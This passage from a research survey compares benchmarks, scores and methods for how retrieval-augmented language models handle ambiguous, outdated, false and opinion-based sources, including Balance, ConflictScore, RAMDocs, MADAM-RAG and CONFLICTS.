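| Model | Sources only | Control prompt | Conflict feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 37 of 50 | 5 of 171 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 16 of 43 | 8 of 207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 25 of 39 | 7 of 182 |
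| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 20 of 41 | 3 of 184 |

All four models improved, and they rarely changed a correct answer. Some of the gain could come from having a second attempt, because there was no control in which the models reconsidered without seeing the conflicts. The test also requires a choice between two options, so it measures whether knowing about a conflict helps a model choose, not whether the model tells the reader about it.

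### Measuring how evenly a response uses its sources

The Balance score, which Yang and colleagues introduced with the ContextConflict dataset, estimates how much each source contributed to the response and then measures how unequal the contributions are. It does this without splitting the response into claims.

The estimate uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Here the result is the predictability of the response, measured as the average log probability that a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, assigns to the response's tokens when given some of the sources. Adding a source that contains what the response says should raise this average. The gain also depends on which other sources are already included, so the Shapley value averages the gain over every order in which the sources could be added.

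Suppose the average log probability is −3.0 with no sources, −2.0 with source A alone, −2.6 with source B alone and −1.8 with both. Adding A raises it by 1.0 if A comes first and by 0.8 if A comes after B, so A's value is the average, 0.9. Adding B raises it by 0.4 if B comes first and by 0.2 if B comes after A, so B's value is 0.3. A's share is 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 75%, and B's is 25%.

The number of combinations doubles with every extra source, from 8 for three sources to 1,024 for ten. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which also uses Shapley values, notes that the calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents.

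A source can have a negative value if the response contradicts it. Yang and colleagues set negative values to zero before they calculate the shares, so a source that the response contradicts looks the same as one that it ignores. They then apply the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, and normalise it to run from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one source contributes everything). With the *n* shares sorted from smallest to largest, the formula is:

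Balance = sum of (2 × rank − n − 1) × share ÷ (n − 1)

For three sources with shares of 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69, the multipliers are −2, 0 and 2. The sum is −0.22 + 0 + 1.38 = 1.16, and dividing by 2 gives 0.58. Despite the score's name, a higher number means a less balanced response. A share of 0.69 is realistic, because the first source contributed that much on average when Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about people or things with the same name.

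Yang and colleagues compared the score with ratings from two people, who judged how much each source had contributed to 108 responses on a scale from 1 to 5. The score agreed with the two raters about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.52 and 0.50, against 0.52). This agreement is only moderate, which suggests that the contributions are hard to judge. GPT-5's ratings agreed slightly better with both people (0.55 and 0.56), so asking a strong model directly may work at least as well as calculating the score.

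In another check on 72 of these responses, they removed the source with the highest or lowest Shapley value and measured how well the model that wrote the response could still predict it. Removing the highest-valued source had a much larger effect than removing the lowest-valued one. This is good evidence that the small scoring model identifies sources that influenced the larger model's responses.

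Rankings of models are less reliable. When Yang and colleagues repeated the calculation with two other scoring models, the rankings stayed broadly the same for shared names but changed for conflicts between perspectives, although they report nearly identical rankings. For conflicts between perspectives, gpt-oss-20b ranked sixth of seven with the default scorer, third with Llama 3.1 8B and first with Gemma 2B. The model ranked as treating opposing views most evenly was different with each scorer.

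An even score doesn't show that a response acknowledged a disagreement. When asked how many monks know the recipe for Chartreuse, a model could reply "two or three, both are possible". That reply might get a Balance score near zero because it draws on both passages, but WikiContradict marks it as incorrect.

### Should every source count equally?

ConflictScore and Balance weight every source equally, which causes problems when one source is wrong. Suppose nine pages give the correct premiere date for season 5 of *Prison Break* and one gives the date on which the season ended. A reply with only the correct date would have a CS-C of 1, the worst possible score, and a CS-R of 0.1. To reach zero, it would have to acknowledge the wrong date, which Cattan and colleagues count as a failure.

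The TruthfulQA test produced a similar error. One model first answered, correctly, that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum. Several official-looking pages said that chewing it was also illegal, and the model switched to that wrong answer after the conflict feedback.

Rewarding equal shares of space can create false balance. Yang and colleagues avoid the worst cases by using Balance only for conflicts in which they consider all the sources valid, but valid sources can still deserve different amounts of space. One of their questions is whether the school day should be longer. Its six sources include a study of extra algebra lessons for struggling pupils in Chicago and an estimate of the average effect of longer school time. The estimate is more relevant to the general question, but a response that gave it more space would score worse.

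*Answer Bubbles* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it measures how evenly AI search summaries cover the sources they cite. In both systems it tested, longer sources were the most over-represented. A score based on equal shares counts this as bias, though a longer page may contain more relevant information.

Sources that repeat each other are another problem. According to *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), documents with the same information each get a low Shapley value because none of them adds much to the others. Suppose four pages repeat one argument and a fifth makes the opposing one. If a response draws equally on the two arguments, the four pages get a share of 0.125 each and the fifth gets 0.5, so Balance is 0.375. To reach zero, the best score, the response would have to draw four times as much on the repeated argument. A response could therefore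 score better by favoring whichever side had published more copies. ConflictScore has the same weakness, since each copy counts as another supporting or contradicting source.

Such repetition is common in practice. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, that had all passed an automatic correctness check. In 33.2% of them, citations that seemed to confirm a claim independently went back to the same original evidence.

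Liu and colleagues reply that source reliability would be easy to add to ConflictScore, because it already labels each source separately. A tester could, for example, give each source a weight between 0 and 1 and add up the weights instead of counting sources. A claim with three supporting sources of weight 1 and one contradicting source of weight 0.1 would then have a contradicting share of 0.1 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.03, instead of 0.25. CS-C would also need a minimum weight, because otherwise even the least reliable source could make a claim count as conflicted.

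Yang and colleagues have little evidence so far that weighting helps. In a preliminary experiment, they asked a model to judge how trustworthy the documents were before it reconsidered its TruthfulQA answers. gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one more correct answer per 600 questions. They also propose weighting the Shapley values by reliability, but leave this for future work.

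Choosing the weights is the hard part. Medicine has an accepted ranking of study designs, and *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a clinical system that treats a contradiction as more significant when better-designed studies support it. Questions about values have no such ranking, so equal weights are easier to defend there. *Super Research* (2026) instead compares a report with a reference map of the research. A report scores well if its certainty and use of evidence match the state of the dispute, even if that means giving the viewpoints unequal space. This seems a better goal, but someone has to build a map for every question.

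### Asking directly whether the answer reports the conflict

Zhao and colleagues instead ask a language model a fixed series of questions about each answer. Does a core claim have a relevant citation? Do at least two cited sources support it, and are they independent? If the retrieved sources disagree, does the answer acknowledge this and attribute each position to its source? Finally, does it weigh the sources' authority, recency and consistency? The check stops at the first failure, and an answer that passes everything gets the top label of 7.

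Under this scheme, an answer such as "A reports X; B reports Y" gets credit for attributing the conflicting claims to their sources, whereas ConflictScore may penalise it. The last question suits factual disputes better than disputes about values, because an answer that fairly sets out two moral positions may have no reason to prefer the more recent one.

Of the 256 Yuanbao answers, 32 (12.5%) failed because they didn't acknowledge a conflict. The true share is probably higher, because 112 answers had already failed for citation problems and were never checked for this. Of the 144 answers that were checked, 22% missed a conflict.

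Zhao and colleagues also used the labels as a reward to train Qwen3-8B to write better answers from a fixed set of documents. On 512 questions, the average label, assigned by a separate judge model, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Most of the improvement came from better citations. Of the answers that reached the question about conflict, 39% failed it before training and 35% failed it after.

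## What happens when ambiguity, false sources and irrelevant pages occur together?

An ordinary search can run into all three problems at once. Among the results for "Michael Jordan", one page may describe another man with the same name, a second may give a false date, and a third may not address the question. A good response includes the answer about the other man and leaves out the false date. However, a system that only counts how many pages support each answer can't tell those two pages apart, because each gives an answer that no other page supports.

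### Different people with the same name

Pages about different people or things that share a name give complementary information, since all of their answers can be correct. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gives the example "When is ACL 2024?" One page has October dates for the Austin City Limits music festival, and another has August dates for the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The paper's benchmark, also called AmbigDocs, requires a response to give every valid answer in the documents and to say which person, place or thing each one belongs to, since the answers alone would be of little use.

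The researchers built AmbigDocs from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. For each name, a program looked for two passages about different subjects that shared some wording but were not near copies. A language model wrote a question that the two passages answer differently, and another step looked for further answers in the remaining passages. This produced 36,098 questions with an average of 2.92 answers. In a check of 100 questions, the researchers found a wrong answer in 4% and a passage that mixed several subjects in 2%. In 2026, Yang and colleagues based the ambiguity conflicts in ContextConflict on AmbigDocs.

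Lee and colleagues sort responses into five types. The examples below answer the question "When did Senator Grundy serve in the United States Senate?"

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Complete | Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930 |
| Partial | Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 |
| Ambiguous | Senator Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 |
| Merged | Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930, and again from 1829 to 1838 |
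| No answer | I don't know |

Lee and colleagues consider merged replies the worst. Llama 2 7B gave one such reply, which had one senator serving in two different centuries. Lee and colleagues don't rank the partial, ambiguous and empty replies, because the best choice depends on the question. If nearly everyone who types a name means the same famous person, one answer may help more than none.

A program assigns the types by searching each reply for words from each answer and each full name. Its agreement with a human annotator (kappa of 0.83) was close to the agreement between two people (0.85). It doesn't check that each answer is paired with the right name, so a reply that swapped the two senators' dates would count as complete. Lee and colleagues found no such reply among the 600 they read.

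GPT-4 gave a complete answer to about 38% of the questions. Two worked examples in the prompt raised this to 58%. On a score from 0 to 1 for giving answers with the right names, all five models reached 0.70 to 0.80 when given one relevant passage. When given the relevant passages together, the best model, GPT-4, scored only 0.47. Filling the prompt up to five passages with other search results lowered its score to 0.36, so pages without an answer also do some harm.

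*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drop on WhoQA, a set of 5,152 questions about Wikipedia subjects that share a name. Each question has two to eight answers, and a response is correct only if it includes all of them. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for three of the eleven models.

| Model | One page at a time | All pages together | All pages, with a warning and examples |
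|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9 | 28.2 | 66.8 |

Requiring several correct answers in one response inevitably lowers the score, but only slightly. If GPT-3.5 had made its usual errors on each page independently, it would have scored roughly 90% when given all the pages together.

The low scores of GPT-3.5 and Qwen also have different causes. GPT-3.5 declined to answer 99% of a sample of its hardest questions, often pointing out that several people had the same name and asking which one the user meant. Qwen declined only 8% of the time on its own hardest questions, and often chose one answer among many. Pham and colleagues call the request for clarification safe but unhelpful, because the user still has to read the pages. Asking is surely better than making an unexplained choice, but both receive the same score.

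### Adding false and irrelevant pages

AmbigDocs and WhoQA contain no planted false sources, so a system can do well by repeating every answer it finds. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) removed this shortcut in RAMDocs, a benchmark introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. They took 500 questions from AmbigDocs, kept one to three valid answers for each, and searched the web for passages of up to 100 words that supported those answers. They then added irrelevant or low-quality passages, as well as false passages in which they had replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one.

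| For each question | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 1 to 3 | 2.20 |
| Passages supporting each valid answer | 1 to 3 | 1.77 |
| False passages | 0 to 2 | 0.61 |
| Irrelevant or low-quality passages | 0 to 2 | 1.08 |
| All passages | | 5.53 |

The number of passages supporting each answer varies by design, because a search usually finds more pages about a famous person than about an obscure one with the same name.

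The average of 0.61 false passages per question implies that at least 39% of the questions have none. The overall score therefore combines questions with all three problems and many with only one or two. Separate scores for these groups would show whether the problems make each other worse.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the task with the question "In which year was Michael Jordan born?" and four passages:

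| Passage | Content | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basketball player was born on 17 February 1963 | Include 1963 |
| 2 | The Berkeley professor was born on 25 February 1956 | Include 1956 |
| 3 | The basketball player was born on 17 February 1998 | Leave out 1998 |
| 4 | The player's college and early professional career | Nothing, since it gives no birth year |

A careful reader could reject 1998 without knowing anything about basketball, because passage 4 mentions that Jordan won a college championship in 1982 and joined the Chicago Bulls in 1984. Oddly, in the model explanation they wrote for this example, Wang and colleagues dismiss passage 4 as useless and simply assert that passage 1 is correct.

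For an obscure person, there may be no such clue. If one passage gives 1963, another gives 1998 and nothing else bears on the date, the reader can't tell which is right, as with the Chartreuse monks. WikiContradict rewards reporting both answers, but RAMDocs requires a choice.

### Scoring only perfect answers

The main score in RAMDocs is a strict form of exact match. A response gets 1 if it includes every valid answer and no answer that comes only from a false passage. Otherwise, it gets 0. Other common scores give partial credit:

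precision = valid answers given ÷ all answers given

recall = valid answers given ÷ all valid answers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a response to the Jordan question lists 1963, 1956 and 1998. It includes both valid answers, so its recall is 1. Two of its three answers are valid, so its precision is 0.67, and its F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 1 ÷ 1.67 = 0.80. It scores zero under strict exact match because it also includes an invalid answer.

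| Response | Recall | Precision | F1 | Strict exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 and 1956 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1963, 1956 and 1998 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1963 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1998 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three failures in the table need different fixes. A system that lists all three years needs to get better at rejecting false sources, while one that gives only 1963 needs to detect that the name is ambiguous. The strict score doesn't distinguish between these failures, and it makes the models look worse than a score with partial credit would. When Wang and colleagues tested a method with Llama 3.3 70B on RAMDocs, its average F1 was 68.6 after one round, but the finished method's strict score was 34.4.

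Wang and colleagues chose the strict score because they want responses to be complete and free of errors. They also argue that precision matters more than recall when sources conflict, since repeating misinformation could do more harm than omitting a valid answer. This is a good reason not to rely on F1, which gives the response with 1998 a higher score than the one with only 1963. But the argument doesn't justify strict exact match, which penalizes an omission as heavily as a falsehood. Reporting precision and recall beside the strict score, as Wang and colleagues do in some experiments, is more informative.

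The strict score is also more lenient than AmbigDocs in one respect. The reply "1963 and 1956" passes, although it doesn't say which Michael Jordan was born in which year. AmbigDocs would class that as a merged answer.

### Two ways to sort the sources

Wang and colleagues propose a method called MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of a language model, called agents, read one document each and then discuss the answer:

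1. Each agent receives the question and a single document, and gives an answer with an explanation. For the Jordan question, the four agents might answer 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown".
2. Another copy of the model, the aggregator, reads the agents' answers and explanations. It lists the answers it considers correct, here 1963 and 1956, and explains why.
3. Each agent reads its document again, together with the aggregator's list and explanation, and can change its answer. The agent with the false document might now withdraw 1998.
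4. The aggregator summarises the new answers. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds at most, and the aggregator's last list becomes the response.

Because each document has its own agent, three pages about the basketball player can't crowd out the single page about the professor, at least in the first step. With an average of 5.5 documents and three rounds, the method needs about 20 calls to the model, compared with one for ordinary RAG.

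*Astute RAG* (2024) describes an older method that compares the retrieved documents with the model's memory. The model first generates text about the question from memory. It then groups the information in this text and the retrieved documents by agreement, separates conflicting information, removes irrelevant material, and labels each group as coming from memory or from the search. It can repeat this step several times. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable one, considering how often an answer appears and whether memory and search both support it.

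This should work well against a single false page. For the Jordan question, the model's answer from memory would probably be about the basketball player, so that answer and passage 1 would form a strong group for 1963. But 1956 would be in a small group of its own, just like 1998, and a rule that picks the most reliable group would reject both.

### A gain on one test and a loss on another

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods against a plain prompt that contained all the documents. They used RAMDocs, 1,000 questions from AmbigDocs, and 1,000 FaithEval questions with contradictory documents. FaithEval's own scoring rewards reporting the contradiction, but Wang and colleagues treated each of its questions as having one correct answer. All figures are percentages under strict exact match.

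| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Plain prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Plain prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
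| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

With every model, Astute RAG scored higher than the plain prompt on FaithEval, which tests false sources, and lower on AmbigDocs, where several answers are valid. With GPT-4o-mini, it gained 13 points on FaithEval and lost 36.5 on AmbigDocs. This is the clearest evidence that a method for selecting one answer can suppress other valid answers. Testing only on false sources would have made the method look like an improvement.

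The size of the loss is less certain. For Qwen, it was only 1.4 points, and the comparison wasn't entirely even. The plain prompt and MADAM-RAG's aggregator both included the Jordan question as a worked example, with two valid answers and a false one, while the prompts for Astute RAG had no example. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, two worked examples raised GPT-4's share of complete answers by 20 points, so the missing example could explain part of the gap. But Wang and colleagues changed Astute RAG's final prompt to ask for all correct answers instead of the best one, which should have helped it on AmbigDocs.

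The benefit against false sources may also be smaller when the errors are not planted for the test. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a test of GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions from QACC, whose contradictions come from ordinary search results. Astute RAG answered 50 correctly and plain RAG answered 48.

Ignoring the documents works fairly well on FaithEval but fails on AmbigDocs. Answering from memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 31% on FaithEval, 10 points higher than when it was given the documents in a plain prompt. On AmbigDocs, it scored 1% from memory because it rarely listed more than one person.

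The plain prompt's instruction to provide all possible correct answers may have lowered the FaithEval scores. The instruction is sensible when a name is ambiguous, but when two documents contradict each other about a single fact, it could encourage the model to list both answers, which would get a strict score of zero.

MADAM-RAG scored highest in every comparison, but its lead on RAMDocs was modest. With Llama, it answered 172 of the 500 questions perfectly, compared with 163 for the plain prompt. The GPT-4o-mini scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions. If so, MADAM-RAG's three-point lead with that model amounts to six questions.

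Wang and colleagues describe RAMDocs as harder than AmbigDocs and FaithEval. Every model and method that used the documents did worse on RAMDocs than on AmbigDocs, even though RAMDocs questions have fewer valid answers on average. But with the plain prompt, Llama and GPT-4o-mini both did better on RAMDocs than on FaithEval. All three models date from 2024, so the table is more useful for comparing methods than for judging current systems.

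Another experiment with Llama shows which parts of MADAM-RAG matter. On FaithEval, replacing the aggregator with a simple joining of the agents' answers lowered the score after three rounds by 19 points. With the aggregator in place, the second and third rounds added 5.3 points. On RAMDocs, the aggregator raised F1 from 59.8 to 68.6 in the first round, but two further rounds raised precision only from 67.4 to 68.6, and recall fell slightly. The repeated discussion, which takes most of the computation, therefore seems to help little when the sources contain several problems at once.

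### When one answer has more pages

To test the effect of unequal support, Wang and colleagues took 200 RAMDocs questions with two valid answers and removed all false and irrelevant documents. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. As the difference grew, Llama 3.3 70B's score with the plain prompt fell by up to 8%. Astute RAG's score also fell, and MADAM-RAG's changed less. Wang and colleagues attribute the declines to a tendency to favour the answer with more documents and drop the other.

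In this test, being less common is no reason to doubt an answer. Two extra pages about the basketball player are not evidence about when the professor was born. The preference for frequent answers that Jin and colleagues found therefore makes the model leave out a valid answer.

In a second test, each question had two valid answers, each supported by one document, and the researchers added one, two or three documents supporting a false answer. The scores of the plain prompt and Astute RAG both fell by 46% as the number of false documents rose. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but stayed the highest throughout.

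This drop is harder to interpret as a failure of judgement. With three false documents, most of the prompt supports the false answer, and a reader with no outside knowledge might well believe it. The test mainly shows that none of these methods stays accurate when false documents are the majority.

The mixed case is difficult because the number of pages that give an answer is useful evidence only when all the pages describe the same person. Two independent pages that give 1963 are a reason to doubt a third that gives 1998, but the count is misleading if the third page is about someone else. A system therefore has to sort the pages by person before it compares their answers. RAMDocs doesn't score that step separately, so a low score could mean that the system confused two people or that it relied on a false page about one of them.

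### Later tests built on the same idea

In *X-MADAM-RAG*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) used 54 records from RAMDocs to build 300 questions with short Chinese and English texts, some of which contradict each other. Their method also reads each text separately. It extracts one answer from each, groups matching answers by a fixed rule, and lists all the groups if there is more than one. They tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than the open ones in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

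Many of the original texts used set phrases such as "the answer is". Kang and colleagues therefore rewrote the texts without these phrases and repeated the test on 100 questions:

| Method | Original texts | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Program that looks for set phrases, with no language model | 100% | 0% |
| All texts in one prompt | 87% | 65% |
| X-MADAM-RAG | 96.7% | 30% |
| X-MADAM-RAG with the correct answer from each text supplied | 100% | 100% |

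On the original texts, a program with no understanding of language got a perfect score, so X-MADAM-RAG's good result there means little. On the rewritten texts, X-MADAM-RAG did much worse than a single prompt. The last row shows that the grouping worked perfectly once it had the right answers, but the model often failed to extract them. A method that reads sources one at a time therefore depends on how accurately the model reads each one. This doesn't refute MADAM-RAG, whose agents can explain and revise their answers, and most of the larger models in WhoQA read single pages very accurately.

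Kang and colleagues also define success differently. One of their scores measures whether a system recognises the conflict and includes the correct answer among those it reports. The reply "the sources disagree: 1963 or 1998" could therefore pass their test, but it would fail RAMDocs because it includes a false date.

Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that tests like RAMDocs don't control for what a model remembers from training, because they use altered public facts and the names of real people. The objection applies especially to the Jordan question, since any large language model is likely to know when the basketball player was born.

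The DRQA benchmark uses invented facts about companies, such as Lee's Market cutting its food waste by 8% in the second quarter of 2024. Each question comes with one correct document and others that are false, outdated or irrelevant. The false documents are worded slightly hesitantly and the outdated ones have earlier dates, so a model can reject them without already knowing the facts. These clues are fairly artificial, because people often state false things confidently.

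*DRNOISE* (2026) gives systems stronger evidence against the false document. Each system searches a fixed collection of documents, to which the researchers add one page that directly states a wrong answer. The system has a fair chance of discovering that the page is wrong, because two separate sets of records lead to the correct answer, though only if the system combines them. Comparing results with and without the page isolates its effect.

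Both designs solve a problem with RAMDocs but leave out ambiguity, since each question has only one correct answer. It should be possible to add ambiguity back. If DRQA had a second invented company also called Lee's Market, with a different figure for food waste, the model would have to tell the two companies apart and reject the false documents about each, and it couldn't rely on memory for either.

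## What happens when one test mixes outdated, false and opinionated sources?

RAMDocs combines ambiguous names with false pages, but none of its questions concerns a changed fact or a matter of opinion. CONFLICTS and ContextConflict cover these as well. CONFLICTS pairs ordinary questions with real web pages, and the model has to work out what kind of response each question needs. ContextConflict is about twelve times larger and is built from older datasets.

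### Building a test from real searches

Cattan and colleagues wanted examples of every conflict type, so they took 458 queries from datasets that tend to produce conflicts:

| Source of the queries | Kind of query | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Yes/no questions on disputed subjects | 162 |
| SituatedQA, geographic part | Questions whose answer depends on the place | 105 |
| FreshQA | Questions about fast-changing facts | 95 |
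| QACC | Unambiguous factual questions | 55 |
| SituatedQA, temporal part | Questions whose answer depends on the date | 41 |

Annotators with linguistic expertise chose each query's conflict type after reading its search results, 9.2 per query on average. They needed to read the results because a search about a fast-changing fact may return only up-to-date pages, so not every FreshQA query could be labeled "outdated". If the first two annotators disagreed, they discussed the label before the third reviewed it. The annotators also wrote down the correct answer for queries that had only one.

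To speed up the reading, Cattan and colleagues showed the annotators an answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had generated from each result separately, and told them to treat these answers as optional hints. For a query about the religion of Persia before Islam, every answer was "Zoroastrianism", so the annotators could quickly see that the sources agreed. But a hint that missed a subtle contradiction may sometimes have influenced the label.

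| Conflict type | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 35% |
| Complementary information | 115 | 25% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | 25% |
| Outdated information | 62 | 14% |
| Misinformation | 5 | 1% |

The annotators could choose "other" but never did, so the five types seem to cover at least these queries. The share of each type depends on which queries the researchers picked, and Cattan and colleagues warn that the shares don't show how common each type is on a search engine. The ConflictingQA queries also came with pages already collected to support both sides, so disagreement is probably more visible there than in an ordinary search.

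A query can be tricky even when its sources don't conflict. For "Where do peaches come from?", some pages say peaches originated in China, while another praises the peaches from a farm in Placerville, California. A good response leaves out the farm because that page answers a different question.

### Three scores for each response

CONFLICTS gives each response up to three scores, all assigned by an LLM judge. The first is factual grounding. The judge checks each sentence of the response against the search results:

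grounding = supported sentences ÷ sentences that state a fact

The second, answer recall, is the share of responses that include the gold answer in any wording. It applies only to the 228 queries with a single correct answer. Since 161 of those have no conflict, a high recall score is weak evidence that a model handles disagreement well.

The third score is the share of responses that show the expected behaviour for the query's conflict type. The judge reads the query, a description of the type and its expected behaviour, a few good and bad examples, and the response. It then gives a pass or a fail.

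The *Prison Break* query, where one page wrongly gives 30 May instead of 4 April, shows why one score isn't enough. The first two replies below come from Cattan and colleagues' examples, and the third is invented for comparison.

| Reply | Grounding | Gold answer included? | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| It premiered on 4 April. It was released on 30 May. | 2 of 2 sentences | Yes | Fail |
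| It premiered on 4 April. | 1 of 1 | Yes | Pass |
| It premiered on 30 May. | 1 of 1, if the judge accepts the false page | No | Probably a pass |

The first reply gets perfect marks on the first two scores because a page supports each sentence and the reply includes the right date. It fails the third because it treats the false page as also correct. The invented reply gives one clear answer, as the expected behaviour requires, but the answer is wrong. The behaviour judge doesn't receive the search results, so it may not detect the error.

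A reader of the benchmark therefore needs all three scores, and ideally the share of responses that pass every applicable check, because separate averages don't show whether the same responses did well on each measure. For ConflictRAG, Wang and colleagues instead combine their measures into a weighted total, with 35% for correct answers, 25% each for detecting and resolving conflicts, and 15% for fidelity to the sources. They use the total only for diagnosis and acknowledge that it favours systems with a separate component for conflicts.

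Researchers can disagree about which responses to reward even when they use the same queries and labels. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reuses CONFLICTS to test whether models abstain when they should. It counts "I don't know" as the right response to all complementary and opinion queries, 230 of the 458, because they have no single agreed answer. On that half of the benchmark, a careful summary of the sources passes under the original CONFLICTS scoring but fails under this one.

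### How much does knowing the type help?

Cattan and colleagues tested each model with four prompts:

- The vanilla prompt asks for a concise answer, with citations, from the search results alone.
- In the pipeline condition, the model first predicts the conflict type. It then answers with a description of that type added to the vanilla prompt.
- The taxonomy-aware prompt describes all five types, and the model names the type and answers in a single step.
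- The oracle prompt adds a description of the gold type, which no real system would have.

The table shows the percentage of responses with the expected behaviour.

| Model | Vanilla | Pipeline | Taxonomy-aware | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.2 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.2 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 |
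| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning first | 68.3 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 89.3 |

When the prompt didn't state the type of conflict, about a third of the responses failed. Adding the correct type raised the score by 24 points on average and nearly removed the differences between models. Qwen moved from the middle of the table to first place. All six models could evidently produce each form of response when the prompt included the correct type.

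Part of the 24 points may come from matching the judge's criteria, since a description of the type also suggests a style of answer. Some of the styles that score well on the benchmark are hard to guess. For example, nothing in the vanilla prompt indicates that a model should combine complementary answers instead of asking the user to clarify.

When the models had to identify the conflict type themselves, the gains were smaller. The two-step pipeline added 9 points on average. For the single-step taxonomy-aware prompt, Cattan and colleagues report an average gain of 5.5 points, although the scores in the table give an average of 6.8. Gemma did better with the prompt and the Gemini models did better with the pipeline, so neither method is clearly better. Even the most accurate model identified only 65.3% of the types correctly.

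The other two scores, answer recall and grounding, were already around 90%, and with the gold type neither moved by as much as two points from the vanilla condition for any model. A benchmark with only those two scores would not have detected the effect.

The percentages depend heavily on the judging. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the vanilla test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 87.9% of responses passed, compared with 65.7% originally.

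### Disputed questions gain, settled ones lose

Cattan and colleagues also report the expected-behaviour score by conflict type for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. They combine outdated information and misinformation because both require the model to choose the correct answer.

| Prompt | Opinion queries | Complementary queries | No-conflict queries | Outdated or false sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
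| Vanilla | 36.2 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| Pipeline | 73.3 | 83.3 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| Taxonomy-aware | 69.8 | 78.1 | 71.0 | 78.8 |
| Oracle | 87.9 | 94.7 | 90.1 | 80.3 |

The opinion queries account for almost all of the pipeline's gain. About 43 more of them passed than with the vanilla prompt, while about six fewer no-conflict queries passed and the other groups hardly changed. The vanilla prompt's request for a concise answer may have contributed to its very low score on opinion queries, because a neutral summary of two positions takes more space than a verdict. But the pipeline included the same request, so the model could follow it and still report the dispute.

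Cattan and colleagues read 40 failed responses from this model. On opinion queries, it gave only one viewpoint or strongly favoured one. On complementary queries, it usually gave one correct answer and left out the others. For example, when asked who has the biggest airport, the model in one response named only King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia, the largest by area. A better response added that Atlanta's airport has the most passengers.

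On no-conflict and outdated queries, the model often made the opposite mistake, expressing doubt or listing several answers when it should have given one. A general instruction to mention disagreement would help with the diabetes and fasting query but encourage the model to hedge about when the *Titanic* sailed. Predicting the wrong conflict type probably does similar damage. If the model mistakes a small difference in wording for a dispute, it will look for two sides to report.

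Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of queries. The pipeline gained 37.1 points on opinion queries and lost 3.7 on no-conflict ones, so it would break even with about ten no-conflict queries for every opinion query, if there were no other types. This ratio is very rough, because the loss comes from only about six queries. A search engine whose users mostly ask about settled facts could end up with worse responses overall. Unnecessary hedging about a date also lowers the score as much as hiding a medical dispute, though many people would consider hiding the dispute worse.

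For outdated and false information, even the gold type raised the score by only 6.1 points, or about four queries. The type indicates that one of the pages is out of date or wrong, but not which one. A model that still can't identify that page may go on listing several answers.

### A larger test made from older datasets

CONFLICTS has too few cases of some types to study them separately. Yang and colleagues built ContextConflict with roughly equal classes, 5,781 items in all:

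| Type | Items | Texts per item (average) | Implicit | Where the items come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1,004 | 2.7 | 37.1% | Scientific claims, CONFLICTBANK |
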